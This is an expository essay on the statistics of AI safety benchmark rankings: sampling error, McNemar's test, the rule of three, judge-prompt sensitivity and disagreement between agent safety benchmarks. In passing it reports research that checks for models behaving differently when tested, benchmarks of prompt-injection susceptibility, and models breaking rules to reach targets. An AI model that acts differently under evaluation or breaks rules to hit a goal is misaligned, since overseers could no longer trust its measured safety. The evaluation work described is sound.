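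In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a similar statistical model to put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index now uses this approach. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap. Without models scored on more than one benchmark, nobody could tell a strong model on a hard test from a weak model on an easy one.

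*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies these methods to responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks covering harmful compliance, needless refusal, contextual harm and truthfulness. It also uses the expected pattern of responses to look for models that behave differently when tested and for unannounced changes to the models behind a company's online service.

If a single ability describes the models, choosing items by difficulty does little damage, because the fit accounts for it. But this requires the better model to be at least as likely to pass every item, and A is better on ordinary requests while B is better on hard ones. In the simplest item response model, where all items have the same discrimination and every model answers every item, models with more passes always get higher ability estimates. In the earlier sample of 11,000 requests, A passes 10,795 and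 B passes 10,880, so the item response model would rank B first, just like the unweighted score, because the responses don't show how common each kind of request is in real traffic.

Ho and colleagues saw signs of the same limitation. On a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted, and on a benchmark that involves images they did worse. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues also think their estimates exaggerate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Hard-case sets that most models fail have the same problem, because uniformly low scores don't show how hard a set is.

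Selecting prompts by their outcomes causes a separate error. If an evaluator fits an item response model only to the prompts that one AI model failed, that AI model will score near the bottom of the ability scale, because the data include none of its passes.

Items that every model passes don't help to rank the models, so evaluators may remove them before fitting. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, removed 1,685 of 20,986 benchmark items, about 8%, because all the generative models they tested gave the same answer. A large share were clear cases from safety tests. But an estimate of how often a model fails should include the items that every model passes, counted as successes.

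To find items with wrong reference answers, Land and Bikel added a ceiling to their statistical model. The ceiling is the chance that even an extremely capable AI model gives the reference answer. For each item, they compared how well the responses fitted ceilings of 100% and zero. A better fit at zero means that stronger AI models are more likely to reject the reference answer. GPT-5.4 compared the reference answers with strong models' judgments and rated 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged items as mislabelled. A simpler statistical model may treat such items as merely very difficult, so difficulty estimates don't protect against the wrong labels that collect in hard-case sets.

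They estimated the models' abilities using only items on which models that did well on the rest of the test also tended to do well, which would be risky in a safety ranking. This filter keeps wrong labels from distorting the abilities, but it can also remove correctly labelled items on which a generally weaker model does better, and those items cause ranking reversals. For A and B, an evaluator would do better to estimate separate abilities for hard and ordinary requests, predict each model's failure rate on both, and weight the predictions by traffic and severity.

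## How much of a safety ranking is noise or grading choice?

Every failure rate in a weighted score is an estimate. The evaluator tried a limited number of prompts, and one judge marked the replies using one set of instructions. Other prompts or another judge would have given somewhat different rates, and sometimes a different ranking.

Suppose a model passes 160 of 200 prompts, a score of 0.80. The standard error is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. Here it is

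$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028,$$

or 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. If a second model answers a different 200 prompts and gets a similar score, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4 points, so a gap of less than 8 points could easily be luck. Halving these errors takes four times as many prompts.

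### When two models answer the same prompts

Developers usually give both models the same prompts, so neither gets an easier set. *McNemar's test* uses this pairing to compare them. It leaves out every prompt on which the models got the same mark and checks whether the rest favour one model more often than coin flips would. In both columns of the table, A passes 160 of 200 prompts and B passes 150.

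| Result | Models with similar weaknesses | Models with different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 148 | 125 |
| Only A passes | 12 | 35 |
| Only B passes | 2 | 25 |
| Both fail | 38 | 15 |
| p-value | 0.013 | 0.25 |

The p-value is the chance that coin flips would split the disagreements at least this unevenly. A split of 12 to 2 is unlikely to be luck, but a split of 35 to 25 could easily be, even though A leads by 5 points in both cases. The number of disagreements matters more than the number of prompts. With fewer than six disagreements, the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold, because even five disagreements would all favor the same model by chance one time in 16.

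When two models are compared, each often does better than the other on some questions, as Llama 3 and its successor did. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 benchmark questions, running each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on 100 hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model was reliably better on 17 problems and reliably worse on 6. They found reliable changes in both directions in all nine comparisons.

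### Why a larger fall can be less significant

OpenAI used McNemar's test in its May 2026 system card to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant (there was no GPT-5.4 Instant) on the Production Benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Marked significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | yes |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | no |
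| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | no |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | yes |
| Sexual/minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | no |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | no |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | no |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | no |

The hate score fell further than the sexual content score, but only the fall in sexual content is marked as significant. This is probably because the categories have different numbers of prompts, which the card doesn't give. The two hate scores would fit a set as small as 52 prompts, with passes falling from 47 to 43. A net loss of four passes can't be significant, because p would be 0.125 even if four prompts went from pass to fail and none went the other way. The 52 is only a guess, but the hate set can't be very large. With 300 prompts, a fall of 7.7 points would be significant at the 5% level however the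 two models' failures overlapped.

The gore scores are consistent with 128 prompts, with passes falling from 111 to 90. That net loss of 21 is significant regardless of how many of the same prompts passed both times. For sexual content, the net loss must be at least six prompts to be significant, so a 5.1-point fall would need a set of more than a hundred. If the set had 400 prompts, 30 replies could have got worse and 10 better, which gives a p-value of 0.002.

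OpenAI calls the unmarked categories "comparable", meaning not significantly different. That label is too reassuring for the hate category. If there were 52 prompts, and six replies got worse and two got better, the 95% interval for the change would run from a 3-point improvement to an 18-point fall, so the test could not have ruled out a large decline.

Testing eight categories at the 5% level also gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The gore result is strong enough that this matters little, but the sexual-content result may not be.

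The card uses a cruder check for the fairness test, where GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.0072 (lower is better). OpenAI reports no statistically meaningful difference because the two confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, particularly when both models answered the same prompts, and a paired test would have been more sensitive.

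### What a test with no failures can show

When a model passes every trial, the standard error formula gives zero, even though a finite test leaves some uncertainty. A better method is to find the highest failure rate that would still plausibly produce a perfect score. A model that fails 1% of the time passes 300 independent prompts in a row with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So if a model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. For $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

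*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this reasoning to eight public test suites. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate would pass every prompt. The 520-prompt column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the 2,100-prompt column matches the largest of the eight suites.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
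|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur also calculates how many prompts without a failure a cautious regulator would need. Suppose the regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, where an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it fails on 1 in 10,000.

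Ranking two models is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. According to Kaur, an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the evaluator would detect it only 23% of the time. If model A passes all 520 and model B fails two, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5.

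These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of one template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

A harm rate also depends on whether evaluators count prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

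An expert red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has also carried out one trial, not a hundred. That one trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a method of attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable to a ninth of what they were. If the method instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed attacks together would provide less evidence than that. An attack success rate alone is therefore not enough to judge how much evidence a failed attack provides. Evaluators also have to try the method on models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

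### Twelve ways to instruct the judge

Adding prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't remove errors that come from the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under twelve sets of instructions. All twelve used the same definition of harm but differed in their wording, in whether they described the judge as an expert, and in whether the judge assessed each reply claim by claim or as a whole.

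| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The replies were identical each time. Rewording alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by as much as 20.1 points, with the method and the description of the judge unchanged.

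The ranking was more stable than the rates. Zhang measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on. The average was 0.89, meaning that two sets of instructions typically disagreed about one of the 15 pairs. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all twelve sets. The reversals were among models in the middle of the ranking. For example, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one set of instructions (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

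Zhang also resampled the requests 1,000 times to account for the choice of requests. The order of GLM-5 and Sonnet depended on the instructions in 84% of the resamples. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's rank as safest model as stable, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 changed in about half the resamples.

Much of the variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. Their average harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across judge instructions, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the judge's instructions can affect the verdict more. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which instructions are best. Sonnet also judged its own replies. When Zhang varied the judge model as well as the instructions, average agreement fell to 0.74.

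### Choosing the settings and the winner

The software that runs a test, often called a *harness*, also requires choices about the prompt template, how random the model's replies are, how many solved examples the model sees, and how the software extracts its answer. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) under 48 combinations of these settings. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, all six possible orders of the three models appeared, so an evaluator could have chosen defensible settings that put any one of them first.

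When Li and colleagues kept only the 27 combinations closest to the defaults of common benchmarks and harnesses, five of the six orders remained. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the less frequent order of one pair of models appeared in 48% of the settings. Part of that disagreement came from mixing settings that scored the model's written answer with settings that compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options. The order never changed among the settings that compared probabilities.

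These results probably exaggerate the problem for widely separated models, because the three models are similar in size and the count includes every change of order, however small the gap. With about 295 questions per test, the standard error of one score can be nearly 3 points, so some reversals are noise. Differences between evaluation packages can be much larger. When the researchers ran one model through three popular packages with nominally the same settings, its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

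How strictly a benchmark is scored can also determine whether a new model appears worse. On IFBench, which tests whether replies follow precise instructions, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring. Under the benchmark's looser scoring, which forgives small formatting differences, the gap was 0.04 points.

### Four benchmarks that disagree

Even with careful grading, two safety benchmarks may measure different things. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often it falls for prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures how often it breaks rules to reach a target. The table gives unsafe results for five of the models.

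| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the twelve models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 if all the rankings are identical, was 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

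One reason is that InjecAgent barely separates the models. Ten of the twelve had no failures in 50 cases, so each could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The other benchmarks test different risks, and a model that refuses harmful tasks may not resist prompt injection.

The AgentDojo results also look suspicious. They imply that all 250 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none of 50 attacks on the same models succeeded in InjecAgent. The researchers calculated the attack success rate as one minus a "security" score, so if they read that score backwards, the safest models would rank last. They attribute the result to very capable agents following all instructions. They also point out that the rankings agree across four AgentDojo settings, such as banking and travel, but reversed scores would agree just as well.

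Recalculating W from the printed scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 with the AgentDojo column as published and about 0.56 with it reversed. The second figure would be clear evidence that the benchmarks agree, so it is premature to conclude that they are unrelated until somebody has checked that column.

### Regrading only the failures

A judge can change a ranking even more if it reviews only some of the replies. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. It isn't a safety test, but developers could regrade safety results in the same way. Pall scored the same answers by strict matching against a reference answer, by a small judge model, phi4-mini, and by a combined rule that accepted an answer if either method did. Under the combined rule, the judge could change a failure to a pass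 but not a pass to a failure.

| Model | Strict matching | Judge alone | Either one accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (9th) | 96.5% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (10th) | 98.0% (tied 1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (tied 7th) | 98.0% (tied 1st) |

The DeepSeek model went from last place to a tie for first because the judge rescued 93 of the 99 errors it reviewed. When the judge could also reject answers, the model tied for seventh. Strict matching can fail a correct answer over its formatting, so some of the rescues were surely right. But Pall checked 14 of this model's errors by hand and disagreed with seven of the ten rescues among them. (All 14 were cases on which two judge models had disagreed, so they don't show how often the rescues were wrong overall.)

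One-sided regrading favours models with many failures, because their scores have the most room to rise. Scores spanned 14.5 points across all models under strict matching but only 3.9 under the combined rule. With scores this close, small differences in how lenient the judge is towards each model can decide the order.

If a safety team has staff review only the replies that an automated judge flagged, it can clear false alarms but won't find harmful replies that the judge passed.

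| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the judge flagged | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms among them | 25 | 5 |
| Violations the judge missed | 30 | 5 |
| Count after staff clear the false alarms | 25 | 35 |
| Real violations | 55 | 40 |

The original count ranked the models correctly, and the review reversed the ranking even though the staff made no mistakes. They corrected the judge's harshness towards A but not its leniency. As with safety classifiers, staff also need to review a random sample of the passes and reweight the results.

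### Which differences survive

In Pall's results, many differences between models stop being statistically significant after correction. Under strict matching, 36 of the 66 pairs among the twelve models differed significantly when tested one at a time. Correcting for the number of tests left 15 or 16. The 406 questions also come from only 34 documents, and accounting for that as well left 11. The differences that survived the correction separate the top of the table from the bottom, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is at the top only under strict matching.

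DeepSeek V3 stays in last place on HarmBench under both resampling and rewording. Sampling error does not explain Grok 4.20's poor result on AgentHarm either, since its 95% interval of 60% to 84% is far above the next model's 11% to 33%. The fall in GPT-5.5 Instant's gore score is too large to be luck, though a second judge might find a smaller one.

The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not hold up, and neither does most of the order among the other models on AgentHarm, which rests on differences of a few tasks out of 50. The same is true of most one-place differences in a published table, such as the lead of six completed attacks to three in AISI's tests. The fall in the hate score may be real, but the test was too small to tell.

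Averaging over several settings doesn't always help, because it can hide a reversal in the ranking. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with either no solved examples in the prompt or two. On one benchmark, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points without examples and led by 16.6 with them. On average, Qwen led by 6.4 points. Among 270 comparisons, they found 16 reversals too large to be noise, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

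Their rule is to name a winner only if its lead is significant in every setting users would care about, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They average over details that nobody reports, such as the order of the answer options. A safety evaluator could treat the judge's wording as one of those details and the kind of attack as a separate setting. The rule leaves many pairs unranked, and when the settings really agree, it needs more data than a simple average to name a winner.
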